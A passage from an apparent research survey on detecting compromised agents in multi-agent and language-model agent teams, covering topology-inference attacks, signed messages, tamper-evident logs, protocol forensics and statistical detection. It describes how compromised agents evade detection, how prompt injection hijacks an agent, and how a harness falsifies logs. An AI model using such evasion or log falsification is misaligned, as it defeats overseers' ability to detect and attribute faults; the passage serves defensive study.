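Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWeaver*, give the attacker control of one agent in the team. The attacker knows which agents take part, and has trained a program on conversations from another team to recognise each agent by how it writes. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, was between 0.88 and 0.98. What follows depends on whether the other agents cooperate:

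- In active mode, the compromised agent persuades its neighbours to forward their conversation histories and to ask their own neighbours to do the same. F1 for the inferred links was between 0.87 and 1.00.
- In passive mode, it identifies only its own neighbours, and a model trained on other teams' topologies fills in the rest. F1 was between 0.79 and 0.82.

The scores don't show how the two modes differ in their errors, which matters when the map is used to find a compromised agent. Active mode reported no false links and missed at most 23 percent of the real ones. Mutual vouching can still work with a map like that. In passive mode, 15 to 17 percent of the reported links did not exist, and 21 to 25 percent of the real ones were missing.

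Xiong and colleagues tested teams of 5 to 20 agents running on small open models, and did not test live systems. The other agents sometimes refused to cooperate, but they did not try to deceive. A defender using the same technique would collect histories from the agents under suspicion, and a compromised agent could send a false one. The published accuracy therefore likely overstates how well the technique would work for a defender.

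### Hiding the links

Operators have reason to keep their topology secret, since it may have been expensive to design and would help an attacker choose targets. In their analysis of how an attacker could choose agents to corrupt, Jin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the whole graph.

MIRAGE, a defence by He and colleagues, lets the agents work over their real links while showing outsiders a false set. It rewrites the agents' texts to remove traces of some real links and adds passages that suggest false ones. On teams built by one of the generators, MIRAGE reduced the AUC of Wu and colleagues' attack to between 0.64 and 0.68. Simpler defences, such as extra instructions to the agents, left it between 0.70 and 0.81.

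MIRAGE works only if the attacker never sees the original messages. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker does see them, and have agents also send fake messages over fake links. Their program tries candidate links and keeps those that change the receiver's behaviour least. The F1 score of the same attack fell from over 0.87 to 0.62. An attacker who knew how many fake messages there were and tried to filter them out did no better, because the filter also removed many genuine ones.

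Three fake links added about 1,000 tokens (word fragments that the model processes) and cut the attack's F1 score by 30 percent. In 16 of 18 combinations of model, topology and task, Cheung and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in the team's accuracy. In the other two, accuracy fell by about two points, but they could not rule out a loss of more than five.

These tests checked that fake messages do not disturb a team that is working normally, but they did not cover compromised senders. Each fake message draws on the sender's own output, so a fake link could carry an attacker's text to an agent that would not otherwise receive it.

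Both defences also mislead defenders who don't work for the operator, such as an auditor, a customer investigating an incident, or another company whose agents work with the team. Suppose C adds up the sales figures wrongly and D writes up the wrong total. If the published transcript hides the link from C to D and suggests one from A to D, an outside investigator would look for the error in A's work.

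An incomplete or partly false map may well hurt an outside investigator more than an attacker. The attacker needs to find only one important agent, and a partly wrong map may be good enough for that, but an investigator who accuses a particular agent needs the links around that agent to be right. The operator could give an auditor the true map in confidence, but an operator with something to hide could hand over a false one, so the auditor would also need records the operator could not have altered.

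## What can signed messages and tamper-evident logs prove?

An auditor can rely much more on a record if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. The basic tool for this is the digital signature. Agent B computes a signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone with B's public key can then check that B's secret key produced the signature and that the message hasn't changed since.

In the ring of five agents, C told D that B had accused A, and D could not always tell whether B or C was lying. Suppose the agents must sign everything they send and attach the signed original whenever they quote each other. If C quotes B without attaching the original, C has broken the rule, and D can prove it to anyone by showing them C's signed message. If C attaches B's signed accusation, but A has a signed message in which B cleared A of the same act, the two messages together prove that B lied in one of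 them. D doesn't have to trust A or C, because neither can forge B's signature.

*As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) defines a proof of culpability as a set of messages, all signed by one agent, that an honest agent could never have sent together. Such a proof would hold even if every other agent were compromised, so it doesn't require an assumed limit on the number of faulty agents. Each message must state which task and round it concerns, because an honest agent may clear another agent in one round and accuse it in a later one.

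A message authenticated with a shared key is weaker evidence than a signed one. If B and C hold the same key, C can check that B wrote a message but can't prove it to D, because C could have written the message itself. Even a signature shows only that somebody used B's secret key, so anyone who steals the key can frame B. Someone must also tie each key to one agent, or an agent found to be compromised can return under a new name.

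### When only some agents can sign

Signatures also lower the vertex-connectivity needed to get a report across an unmapped network, from 2t + 1 to t + 1, because the receiver needs only one unaltered copy to verify the report. The ring is therefore enough when one agent is compromised.

Teams that combine agents from several suppliers may include some that can't sign messages. In *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models*, Chotkan, Cox and colleagues present DualRC, a protocol for such networks. Agents forward any signatures they have, along with a list of the agents each copy of the message has passed through. A receiver accepts a message if its signature is valid or if it arrives by t + 1 routes that share no intermediate agent.

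DualRC can also use agents that everyone knows to be honest. The receiver deletes them from each route before checking for overlaps, since they would not have altered anything. If everyone trusts M in the two triangles, for example, P can accept what M passes on from R. No single connectivity figure covers all these mixtures, so Chotkan and colleagues give a procedure that checks whether the protocol works on a particular network. The procedure requires a map of the network, although the agents can run the protocol without one.

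Titu (2025) built the first working version in *Reliable Communication in Known Networks under the Hybrid Authentication Model*. Delays and traffic fell considerably even when only some agents could sign messages. Adding protected hardware brought modest further gains.

### PeerReview

Most misbehaviour doesn't involve two contradictory messages. If C adds up the figures wrongly and sends everyone the same total, its signature proves only that C sent that total. To prove the error, somebody has to know what C received and what it should have done with it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general system for this:

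1. **Logging.** Each agent keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash: hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)). Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining the items together, and s, t and c are the entry's number, type and content. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it.
2. **Exchanging receipts.** When C sends D a total, it attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. D logs the total and returns an acknowledgement with its own signed hash. Each now has proof that the other logged the message.
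3. **Comparing.** Agents forward the hashes that C signed to C's witnesses, a few agents assigned to check C. The witnesses ask C for the part of its log that connects those hashes. If C keeps one log for B and another for D, it can't produce a single chain that contains them all.
4. **Replaying.** Each witness runs a correct copy of C's program on the inputs in C's log. If the outputs differ from those in the log, C is guilty.
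5. **Sharing evidence.** Other agents fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it themselves.

In an example adapted from the paper, B has ten units of storage to lend and grants eight to A and five to C. Each grant looks correct to its recipient. If B logs both grants, replaying the log shows that a correct program would have refused the second. If B records them in separate logs, the third step exposes the split.

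PeerReview needs far fewer honest agents than the testing methods do. For each agent, either that agent or at least one of its witnesses must be honest. If all of C's witnesses are compromised, C may escape detection, but those witnesses can't convict an honest agent. In the testing plan for two culprits, by contrast, three colluding agents could make the reader blame two honest ones.

However, PeerReview doesn't always identify the agent that broke the rules first. If D sees C break the rules, hides this and passes on the result, PeerReview guarantees only that the honest agents will eventually expose or permanently suspect one of the agents involved.

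If 10 percent of 1,000 agents may be compromised, each agent needs 100 witnesses to guarantee detection. Haeberlen and colleagues also calculated that six randomly chosen witnesses per agent keep the chance that any agent has only compromised witnesses to about one in a thousand. In an email system, five witnesses per agent raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. When each file server replayed the work of two others, its capacity fell to about a third. Replaying a language-model agent's work would mean paying for each model call again for every witness.

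### Proving who caused a disagreement

Replay is often unnecessary when agents vote on a joint decision, because their signed votes are already evidence. Suppose A, B, C and D vote on whether to pay an invoice, and each accepts a result once it has three matching votes. C and D are compromised. They sign "pay" for A and "refuse" for B, so A and B reach opposite decisions, each with three signed votes. A and B then compare the votes and find that C and D signed both ways.

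In general, if each of n agents waits for n − t votes, two conflicting sets of votes share at least

(n − t) + (n − t) − n = n − 2t

signers. With the usual n = 3t + 1, that makes t + 1 provable culprits, which is more than the protocol was designed to tolerate. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, in *Polygraph*, presented the first agreement protocol with a guarantee of this kind.

Real protocols are more complicated because a vote can fail, and a new leader then tries again. An honest agent may vote for a different value in a later attempt if it has evidence that the first value did not win. PBFT, a widely studied protocol, requires the new leader to publish signed statements from 2t + 1 agents about the value each was last committed to. To reverse a decision, compromised agents have to sign false statements that conceal their earlier commitment, and comparing these statements with their earlier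 votes proves that they lied.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, worked out how many culprits an investigator can prove guilty after a disagreement among 3t + 1 agents:

| Protocol | Most compromised agents covered | Honest agents' logs needed | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff, where votes state which earlier attempt they rely on | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
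| HotStuff, where votes contain a hash of the earlier result | 2t | t + 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff, where votes contain neither | t + 1 | all | at most 1 |
| PBFT with shared-key codes | none | – | 0 |
| Algorand | none | – | 0 |

The three versions of HotStuff are equally safe and differ only in what agents include in one type of vote. If the votes contain no link to earlier results, nobody can show which proposal a compromised agent was answering. PBFT with shared-key codes can't prove who sent a vote, because the agent that received it could have forged it.

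Algorand fails for a different reason. Its compromised agents can cause a disagreement just by withholding votes from some honest agents. An investigator can't tell whether the compromised agents withheld the votes or the other agents are lying about not receiving them.

Some faster protocols use only 2t + 1 agents and assume that messages arrive on time. Sheng and colleagues proved that no such protocol can guarantee proof against more than one culprit, even with every honest agent's log. The counting argument gives the same limit, since two groups of t + 1 among 2t + 1 agents may share only one member.

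A designer can avoid most of these differences by adding a confirmation step. In *As easy as ABC*, agents first run any agreement protocol that doesn't depend on prompt delivery. Each then signs the result and waits for n − t matching confirmations before acting. However many agents are compromised, honest agents can disagree only if at least n − 2t agents sign two different confirmations. The full version adds two rounds of messages. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reduces the extra traffic so that it grows more slowly than n².

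Systems designed to tolerate only crashes need such additions even more. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) points out that one Byzantine agent can make honest agents disagree in Raft and Paxos, the two dominant protocols of this type. It also shows how to modify them to identify a culprit.

Changing membership is harder to deal with. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) proves that no protocol can both keep running as participants come and go and guarantee proof of guilt after a disagreement. The paper proposes adding checkpoints. The system keeps running, but the guarantee covers only decisions up to the latest checkpoint.

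### When an agent stays silent

If C denies receiving the figures from B, B can disprove this by showing C's signed acknowledgement. If B has none, B may never have sent the figures, the network may have lost them, or C may have received them and refused to acknowledge them.

PeerReview deals with this by having B give the message to C's witnesses, who forward it. C is suspected until it acknowledges the message. This usually gets the figures delivered, but it doesn't establish who was at fault the first time. A compromised agent can therefore refuse to cooperate until challenged and never be exposed. Haeberlen and colleagues tested this strategy in a video-sharing network, where each participant was supposed to pass on what it received. A participant that forwarded data only when challenged still got most of the video, but it sent more traffic than if it had cooperated.

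*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues) proves that if there is no reliable limit on how long messages take, a permanent conviction must be based on a message that the agent should not have sent. Otherwise, the system could convict an honest agent whose messages were merely slow.

If the network is somewhat more reliable, agents can use missing messages to prove that another agent is compromised. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard agreement protocols can be extended to identify the agents that caused a stall, provided that delivery is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half of the agents are compromised. Neither limit can be relaxed for protocols that otherwise tolerate as many faults as possible.

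In their method, after each failed period, agents blame those they consider responsible. While delivery is reliable, honest agents never blame one another, so a majority never blames an honest agent. If most periods are reliable, an agent that a majority blames in more than half of the periods must be compromised. The full method first discards periods in which too few agents are blamed or the blame doesn't match enough other periods, so that it always finds at least one culprit. Unlike two contradictory signatures, this evidence depends on an honest majority.

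### Signatures from a hijacked agent

Suppose D reads a web page containing a prompt injection and writes a false summary. D's program still adds a valid signature. E can use the signature to prove that D sent the summary if D later denies it, but not to tell that the summary is false.

The agent's design can at least protect its earlier records. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work across the internet, keeps the signing key in a separate part of the software that the language model can't reach. An attacker who takes over the model can't rewrite earlier log entries. But entries made after the takeover also have valid signatures, so an investigator still has to work out when the takeover happened.

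Contradictory signed messages are also weaker evidence against language models than against conventional programs. If A and C each ask B whether the currency table has changed, an honest B may generate two different answers, and two differently worded summaries would rarely prove anything. The rule against contradictions is therefore safest for fixed fields, such as an amount or a yes-or-no answer, that B's program fills in once and copies to everyone.

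### Replaying a language model

PeerReview can treat any difference between log and replay as proof only because it assumes that an honest program always produces the same output from the same inputs. Programs that use random numbers or clock times can meet this requirement by logging them. Logging the random seed isn't always enough for language models. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a model can answer the same prompt differently even with identical settings and hardware. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total and sometimes the model's next word. A witness that required an exact match could therefore judge an honest agent to be faulty.

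One solution is to make the model's output repeatable. Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this. *LLM-42* proposes generating text in the usual way, having the same model verify it, and going back whenever there is a mismatch.

Another approach is to allow for small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each generated token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts using the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers (AUC above 0.999). This is strong statistical evidence, but not the kind of proof PeerReview provides. The method also requires a trusted copy of the model, which an outside witness may not have.

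Even perfect replay would not reveal that D had been hijacked. The witness would give the same model the same web page, get the same false summary and conclude that D had followed its program. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledged in general terms that their system detects violations of the protocol, not harmful behaviour that the protocol allows. Replay is better suited to catching an operator who swaps the model or edits its answers.

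The log can still help an investigator trace the attack. If the injected text came from C, D's log contains a message with C's signature. If it came from a web page, it may be unsigned, and D's log may be the only evidence of what the page contained.

### Who writes the log

PeerReview relies heavily on the receipts in its second step, because C can't leave a message out of its log if D holds C's signature for it. Most agent software has no such second record. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and calls its tools, also writes the log.

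Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. They added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a model reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification every time, because it shows only that nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it.

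Logs can be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model.

The best of three language models that read the logs noticed only about half of the alterations Dai and colleagues had made. It was far more effective to keep a second log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model, and then compare the two logs. In one set of tests, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The comparison would not expose a hijacked model, however, because both logs would contain the same harmful output.

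Draft standards address only part of this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) reviews AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on how agents obtain permission to act. AIMS requires tamper-evident logs with at least seven fields. These include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log that meets the minimum could show that D sent an email without showing to whom. AIMS also specifies that a user's click on "confirm" in a chat window counts as authorization only if it corresponds to a permission issued by a separate authorization server.

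Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show why the separate server matters. A company claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation and the mail gateway recorded delivery, but the authorization server's complete log contains no permission, which disproves the claim. For another email, the server has lost its log for the relevant hour, so nobody can establish whether the email was approved.

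A different IETF draft covers the format of agent logs. According to *AUDITA* (2026), it specifies hash chains and makes signatures optional, but each log has a single writer and there are no receipts. If C and D disagree about whether a message was sent, an investigator may not be able to tell from logs in this format which agent is right.

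## Can the culprit be inferred from behaviour when direct tests are noisy or missing?

An investigator often has neither tests nor signed logs to check, because the agents can't judge one another's work and nobody kept a reliable record. The investigator must then rely on the agents' ordinary behaviour, such as the numbers they announce, the choices they make, or whether messages sent through them arrive. That can be enough to identify a culprit if the investigator knows how honest agents would have behaved.

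### Agents that average numbers

Control engineers study groups of agents that agree on a number by repeated averaging, as a fleet of vehicles might to settle on a common speed. In each round, every agent sends its number to its neighbours, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and theirs. If x(t) is the list of numbers in round t, and W is the table of weights, then x(t + 1) = Wx(t).

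One compromised agent can ruin this. If it ignores its neighbours and keeps announcing the same number, everyone else gradually moves to that number.

Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, describe any such misbehaviour as an unknown input:

x(t + 1) = Wx(t) + u(t).

The list u(t) contains what each agent adds to its correct number, so an honest agent's entry is always zero. An observer sees only its neighbours' numbers and must use them to work out which agents have nonzero entries. Every agent, honest or not, announces the same number to all its neighbours.

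The observer uses residuals. A residual is the gap between what the observer saw and what it should have seen if certain agents were honest. Suppose the agents in the ring of five give equal weight to their own number and their two neighbours' numbers, and all of them hold 10. After one normal round, B announces 13 instead of 10, and then follows the rules again. A sees only B and E. To test whether E could be the culprit, A assumes that B, C and D are honest:

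1. B's new number should be the average of the last numbers held by A, B and C. A can therefore calculate what C must have held in three successive rounds: 10, 19 and 10.
2. In the same way, C's numbers show what D must have held: 37, then 1.
3. But an honest D would have averaged C's 10, its own 37 and E's 10, which gives 19. The residual is 1 − 19 = −18, so E can't be the only culprit.

If A instead assumes that C, D and E are honest, the residual is zero. The assumptions that only C or only D is compromised both fail. A can therefore identify B as compromised, even though it never saw C's or D's numbers.

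### Why malicious agents require more connections

A could not have identified B if B had made the same error in the first round. Suppose C had started with 19, D with 1 and the others with 10. An honest B would then announce 13, the average of 10, 10 and 19. E should announce 7, but a compromised E could announce 10. C and D would both hold 10 after that round, so every agent would have the same number as if all had started with 10 and B had made the error. A could therefore never tell whether B or E was compromised.

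This works because B and E together separate A from C and D, so A can't check what C and D started with. In general, if 2k agents separate an observer from part of the network, either half of them could be compromised and act as if the hidden agents had started with different numbers. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, for almost every choice of weights, honest agents can identify any k malicious agents if the network is (2k + 1)-vertex-connected. Nesterenko and Tixeuil's agents need the same connectivity to recover a map.

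If k faulty agents do not collude, (k + 1)-vertex-connectivity is enough to identify them. An accidental error could also be blamed on an innocent agent, but that explanation would require an unlikely coincidence over several rounds. Lower connectivity is not enough, because k agents could then separate the observer from the faulty ones and imitate their errors, as M can in the two triangles.

The ring is 2-vertex-connected, which is enough to identify one faulty agent but not one malicious agent. The result for faults is weaker than it sounds, because Pasqualetti and colleagues call an agent faulty only if its behaviour has no other possible culprit, and malicious otherwise. Even an accidental slip by B in the first round would count as malicious.

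To find k culprits, the method calculates a residual for each member of every set of k + 1 suspects. A set that contains all the culprits also contains at least one honest agent, and the method clears that agent when its residual settles at zero. In one example, eight agents form a 3-vertex-connected network, and agents 3 and 7 add random numbers. Agent 1 examines all 35 sets of three suspects. In the set of agents 3, 4 and 7, the residual for agent 4 falls to zero, so agents 3 and 7 remain suspects. If the culprits were malicious and knew everyone's numbers, agent 1 could be unable to tell whether they were agents 2 and 4 or agents 6 and 8.

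The number of sets grows quickly. With 50 agents and five culprits there are nearly 14 million, and each agent would have to update its calculations after every round.

If every agent sees every other agent, an honest agent can identify any number of culprits, because it learns all the starting numbers in the first round and can calculate everything that should follow. But no residual reveals a lie about a starting number. If B in the ring should start with 10 but announces 60, the final average rises from 10 to 20 even though every later calculation is correct.

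### Using only the nearby part of the network

The method above requires each agent to know all the links and weights. Pasqualetti and colleagues also give a version for networks made up of groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. An agent calculates residuals from its own group's weights, ignoring the other groups. Outside influence makes even honest agents' residuals differ slightly from zero, so the agent accuses only those whose residuals exceed a threshold.

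In a simulated network of three groups, each with one misbehaving agent, the honest agents could identify the culprit in their own group after five rounds. This held when the links between groups had weights of at most 0.01 and the errors were between 0.1 and 3 in size. A compromised agent can escape by keeping its errors small. The honest agents must decide early, because outside influence builds up over time and eventually hides the difference. The method also requires dividing the network into suitable groups beforehand, and the paper leaves open how to do so.

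A related paper, *Identifying Cyber Attacks via Local Model Information* by Pasqualetti, Carli and colleagues, removes the limit on the size of errors but relies on trusted leaders. Each leader knows only the links within a certain number of steps. It works out which starting numbers could explain what it saw, then compares these possibilities with those of the other leaders. If no set of starting numbers fits everyone's observations, some agent has misbehaved. This procedure detects misbehaviour but does not identify the culprit. It also requires a network in which no misbehaviour can be mistaken for an unusual set of starting numbers.

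### Blaming one player for an unlikely result

In averaging, an honest agent's next number follows exactly from the previous ones, but many agents are supposed to act partly at random. Suppose n players each follow a prescribed random rule, and together they almost always reach some target. If they miss it, one of them may have broken its rule, but the miss could also be bad luck.

Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Deviator*, consider an outside observer who knows the rules and sees everything the players do. A blame function names one player for every record that misses the target. They proved that if honest players reach the target with a probability above 1 − ε, there is a blame function whose error is at most

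2√((n − 1)ε),

provided that at most one player deviates. The error is the probability that the players miss the target and the function blames someone who followed the rules. If honest players are certain to reach the target, the error can be zero.

For a team of five that would miss the target by chance once in 10,000 attempts, the bound is 4 percent. At one chance miss in 100 attempts, it is 40 percent. The bound is a share of all attempts, so even 4 percent can be too much. If a deviator spoils only 4 percent of attempts, the function could blame an innocent player for every spoiled attempt and still be within the bound.

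In one example with a simple blame function, player A chooses 0 or 1 in odd periods and player B does so in even ones. In period m, the player is supposed to choose 1 with probability μ/m, where μ is a small number. They miss the target if B chooses 1 immediately after A does. With μ = 0.1, honest players miss it about 0.7 percent of the time.

For every period m in which A chose 1, the observer adds 1/(m + 1) to a total. If the total exceeds 1, the observer blames A, and otherwise B. Suppose A chose 1 in periods 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B chose 1 in period 8. The total is

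1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 ≈ 1.04,

so the observer blames A. If A had chosen 1 only in period 7, the total would be 1/8, and the observer would blame B.

The rule seldom blames an honest player, whatever the other player does. An honest A has an expected total of about 0.07, so its total exceeds 1 at most 7 percent of the time. An honest B's chance of choosing 1 right after A does is at most 0.1 times A's total, so the rule blames it at most 10 percent of the time when that total is 1 or less. The general formula gives a weaker limit of about 17 percent.

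No rule can avoid such errors completely. A might cheat by choosing 1 in period 1, and an honest B might then choose 1 in period 2, which has a probability of 5 percent. Or an honest A might choose 1 in period 1, which has a probability of 10 percent, and B might then cheat by choosing 1 in period 2. If both players follow the rules from then on, the record is the same in both cases. Alon and colleagues use this example to show that the square root in their bound is unavoidable.

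### Why the general proof gives no usable rule

The proof treats the problem as a game between an adversary, who picks the deviator and its strategy, and a statistician, who must name the deviator. Suppose first that the statistician knows which strategy each player would use if it deviated. For each player, the statistician can then calculate how many times more likely that player's choices are under its deviating strategy than under its prescribed one. Blaming the player with the highest ratio keeps the error to at most √((n − 1)ε).

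In reality the statistician doesn't know the adversary's strategy. The minimax theorem shows that some rule for assigning blame, possibly a random one, does equally well against every strategy. Replacing the random choice with a definite one at most doubles the error, which explains the 2 in the formula.

The theorem proves that the blame function exists but does not specify it. Even twenty coin tosses have more than a million possible records, and the function must assign blame to a player for each record that misses the target. To find it, the statistician would have to weigh these choices against every possible strategy of every player.

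Finding a blame function by hand can be difficult even with two players. Alon and colleagues describe players who take turns tossing a coin to move a marker one step left or right. With fair coins, the marker is certain to reach a given point eventually. A deviator can prevent this by moving the marker away whenever it gets too close. To avoid an obvious bias, the deviator must move it back towards the point at other times, which keeps the marker from wandering far. Each fair toss increases the square of the marker's distance from the point by 1 on average, so the deviator's moves have to reduce it. The observer can look for that difference, but the full rule has four steps and requires an infinite record. For n tosses, the theorem guarantees a blame function whose error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4). Cutting this limit on the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many tosses, and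 the limit for the explicit rule is much weaker.

They don't know whether a similar theorem holds when several players deviate together.

### When the agents must agree on the culprit themselves

An outside observer with a complete record has an advantage over the agents, who may see different parts of what happened. To act together, the agents need common knowledge of the culprit's identity, meaning that each of them knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, ask whether a computer can design a strategy that always produces this common knowledge.

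If the agents can't see the state of the whole system, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the culprit can be inferred from behaviour. Suppose a deviation by X would at first look the same as one by Y, and two witnesses must steer the system into a particular state to find out whether X or Y deviated. Designing a strategy to detect the deviator is then as hard as designing a strategy for two partly informed players to reach a goal against an opponent, which is known to be undecidable.

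If everyone can see the state and only the actions are partly hidden, an algorithm can decide whether a strategy exists and construct one if it does. The algorithm tracks which suspects each agent still considers possible and which ones each agent thinks the others consider possible. The number of suspects is finite, and the uncertainty about them can only shrink.

In one of their examples, each agent either beeps or stays silent, and a silent agent can tell only whether at least one neighbour beeped. If A in the ring hears a beep when both its neighbours, B and E, should be silent, it can't tell which of them is responsible, and the agents have to work this out from later beeps. No strategy can succeed on networks that are not 2-vertex-connected, as in Tomala's theorem. The agents in this example also know the whole network.

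### Learning whom to trust from weak signals

Sometimes an agent gets a hint about whether each sender can be trusted, but the hint is often wrong. Robots, for example, can look for signs of a fake identity in a radio signal. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, by Akgün, Dayı and colleagues, shows how honest agents can combine many such hints.

Links in their model may run in one direction only, so an agent may send messages to someone it never hears from. In every round t, agent i receives a signal αᵢⱼ(t) between 0 and 1 about each agent j that sends to it. The signals have an average above 1/2 if j is honest and below 1/2 if j is compromised. Agent i adds them up:

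βᵢⱼ(t) = Σ (αᵢⱼ(s) − 1/2), for s = 0 to t.

It then forms an opinion pᵢq(t) about every agent q:

- If i hears from q directly, the opinion is 1 when βᵢq(t) ≥ 0 and 0 when it is negative.
- Otherwise, the opinion is the average of the previous opinions of i itself and all the senders that i currently trusts.

Agent i trusts q if the opinion is at least 1/2.

Suppose B and C have found from their own signals that F is compromised, so their opinion of F is 0. A hears from B and C but not from F, and its opinion of F starts at 1. If A trusts B and C, its opinion falls to 1/3 after one round and 1/9 after two. A compromised sender can mislead A by praising F, but only until A's own signals show that the sender can't be trusted.

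Akgün and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, every honest agent eventually classifies all the others correctly and keeps doing so. The proof requires that any honest agent can reach any other through honest agents, following the direction of the links, and that each compromised agent has a link to at least one honest agent.

The theorem doesn't require an honest majority, because what compromised agents say cannot change the direct signals. In the simulations, 60 of 100 agents were compromised and always reported the opposite of the truth. Signals were spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.75 for honest senders and from 0.25 to 0.65 for compromised ones. A single signal therefore points the wrong way more than a third of the time, but the sum after 50 rounds is wrong in about 1 in 1,000 cases. In 500 trials with the honest agents arranged in a ring, they took an average of 113 rounds to all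 get every classification right. With random links, they took 58.

The signals must meet demanding conditions. They must be independent from round to round and between pairs of agents, and their averages must not change over time. As with Alweiss's repeated questions, adding more signals won't correct a shared blind spot. If a compromised agent can raise its average signal above 1/2, everyone who hears from it will eventually trust it and treat its opinions as honest.

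Honest agents may never identify a compromised agent that sends them nothing directly. In a test with two honest and two compromised agents, one compromised agent sent nothing to either honest agent. The other compromised agent vouched for it early on, before the honest agents had learned to distrust the agent doing the vouching. The honest agents misclassified the silent agent in all ten trials. The same could happen with invented agents, since no honest agent receives anything from them directly.

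### Locating failures from the routes that work

When the only evidence is whether a message got through, Boolean network tomography is a way to locate failed nodes. Trusted monitors send test messages to one another along known paths, and a path works exactly when every node on it works.

Ma, He and colleagues (2015), in *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements*, give a small example with three monitors and four other nodes, v1 to v4. The network allows these tests:

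| Path | Nodes on it |
|---|---|
| Monitor 1 to monitor 2 | v1 |
| Monitor 2 to monitor 3 | v4 |
| Monitor 1 to monitor 3 | v2 and v4 |

If only the third path fails, v2 must have failed, because the second path shows that v4 works. If the second and third paths both fail, v4 has failed, and v2 may have failed too. No path includes v3, so the tests can't show whether it works.

Two possible sets of failed nodes can be told apart exactly when some path passes through one set but not the other. Locating every set of up to k failures therefore requires such a path for any two sets of at most k nodes. Ma and colleagues derive a condition that is easier to check. It is enough that, for any node v and any k others, some path passes through v and avoids those k. At a minimum, such a path must exist for any k − 1 others, because if those nodes all failed and blocked every path through v, nobody could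 tell whether v had failed too.

Control over the paths makes a large difference. If the monitors in the example can choose any route without loops, they gain three more paths, including one that contains only v3. They can then locate up to three failures. If they can also send a message to a node and back, they can test each of the four nodes separately.

When such return trips are possible, the condition is that removing any k − 1 non-monitor nodes still leaves each remaining node with a route to a monitor. If routes can't contain loops, the monitors need more connections. *Fundamental Theories in Node Failure Localization* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that monitors can then locate any number of failures only if every node has at least two monitors as neighbours.

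With fewer monitors, the network's connectivity limits how many failures can be located. Galesi, Ranjbar and Zito study monitors that attach to two separate sets of nodes and can use every loop-free path between them, in *Vertex-Connectivity for Node Failure Identification in Boolean Network Tomography*. Their bounds imply that on the ten-dimensional hypercube, attaching monitors to ten processors in each set is enough to locate any eight failures, and no arrangement can locate more than ten. This is close to the limit of ten for mutual testing, although here no processor has to judge another.

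The monitors also need enough paths. Locating a single failure among 100 nodes, or establishing that there is none, means distinguishing 101 cases. Six paths give only 64 possible combinations of results, so the monitors need at least seven. *On Fundamental Bounds of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* (Bartolini, He and colleagues, 2019) derives upper limits on the number of nodes whose failures can be identified, which also account for the routes and their maximum length. Choosing the best set of paths is NP-hard.

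Tomography suits crashes much better than attacks. If v4 in the example forwards the test message from monitor 2 but drops the one from monitor 1, only the third path fails, and the monitors wrongly identify v2 as the culprit. A compromised agent could also forward every test message and alter the real ones.

### Which methods work when links are unknown?

Trust learning is the method that works best when the network is only partly known. An agent needs to know only which other agents exist and which of them send it information. The honest agents must still be connected in the right way, and none of them can check this from its own position.

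Blame functions don't require a map of the network either, as long as the observer has a complete record of the players' actions and knows their prescribed rules. But unknown links matter if those rules depend on private messages. For example, if B should choose 1 more often after a warning from C, an observer who doesn't know that C can warn B may mistake B's honest response for a deviation.

Full residuals don't work when some links are unknown. If B also averages in D's number over a link that A doesn't know about, B's honest announcements won't match A's calculations, and A may wrongly accuse B. The local version still works when unknown links outside the observer's group have weak influence, but not when there are strong unknown links within the group.

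Tomography doesn't require a full map of the network, but it does require an exact list of the nodes each test passed through. If the third test in the example actually went through v3 instead of v2, a failure of v3 would look like a failure of v2. Each test message could carry a record of its route, but a compromised agent could falsify that record.

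## How well do detectors find compromised language-model agents?

Residuals and blame functions work only if the observer knows exactly how an honest agent would behave. Nobody can write down such rules for an agent that composes free text. Detectors for teams of language-model agents instead learn from example conversations, and pick out agents whose messages look abnormal. Most follow the same four steps:

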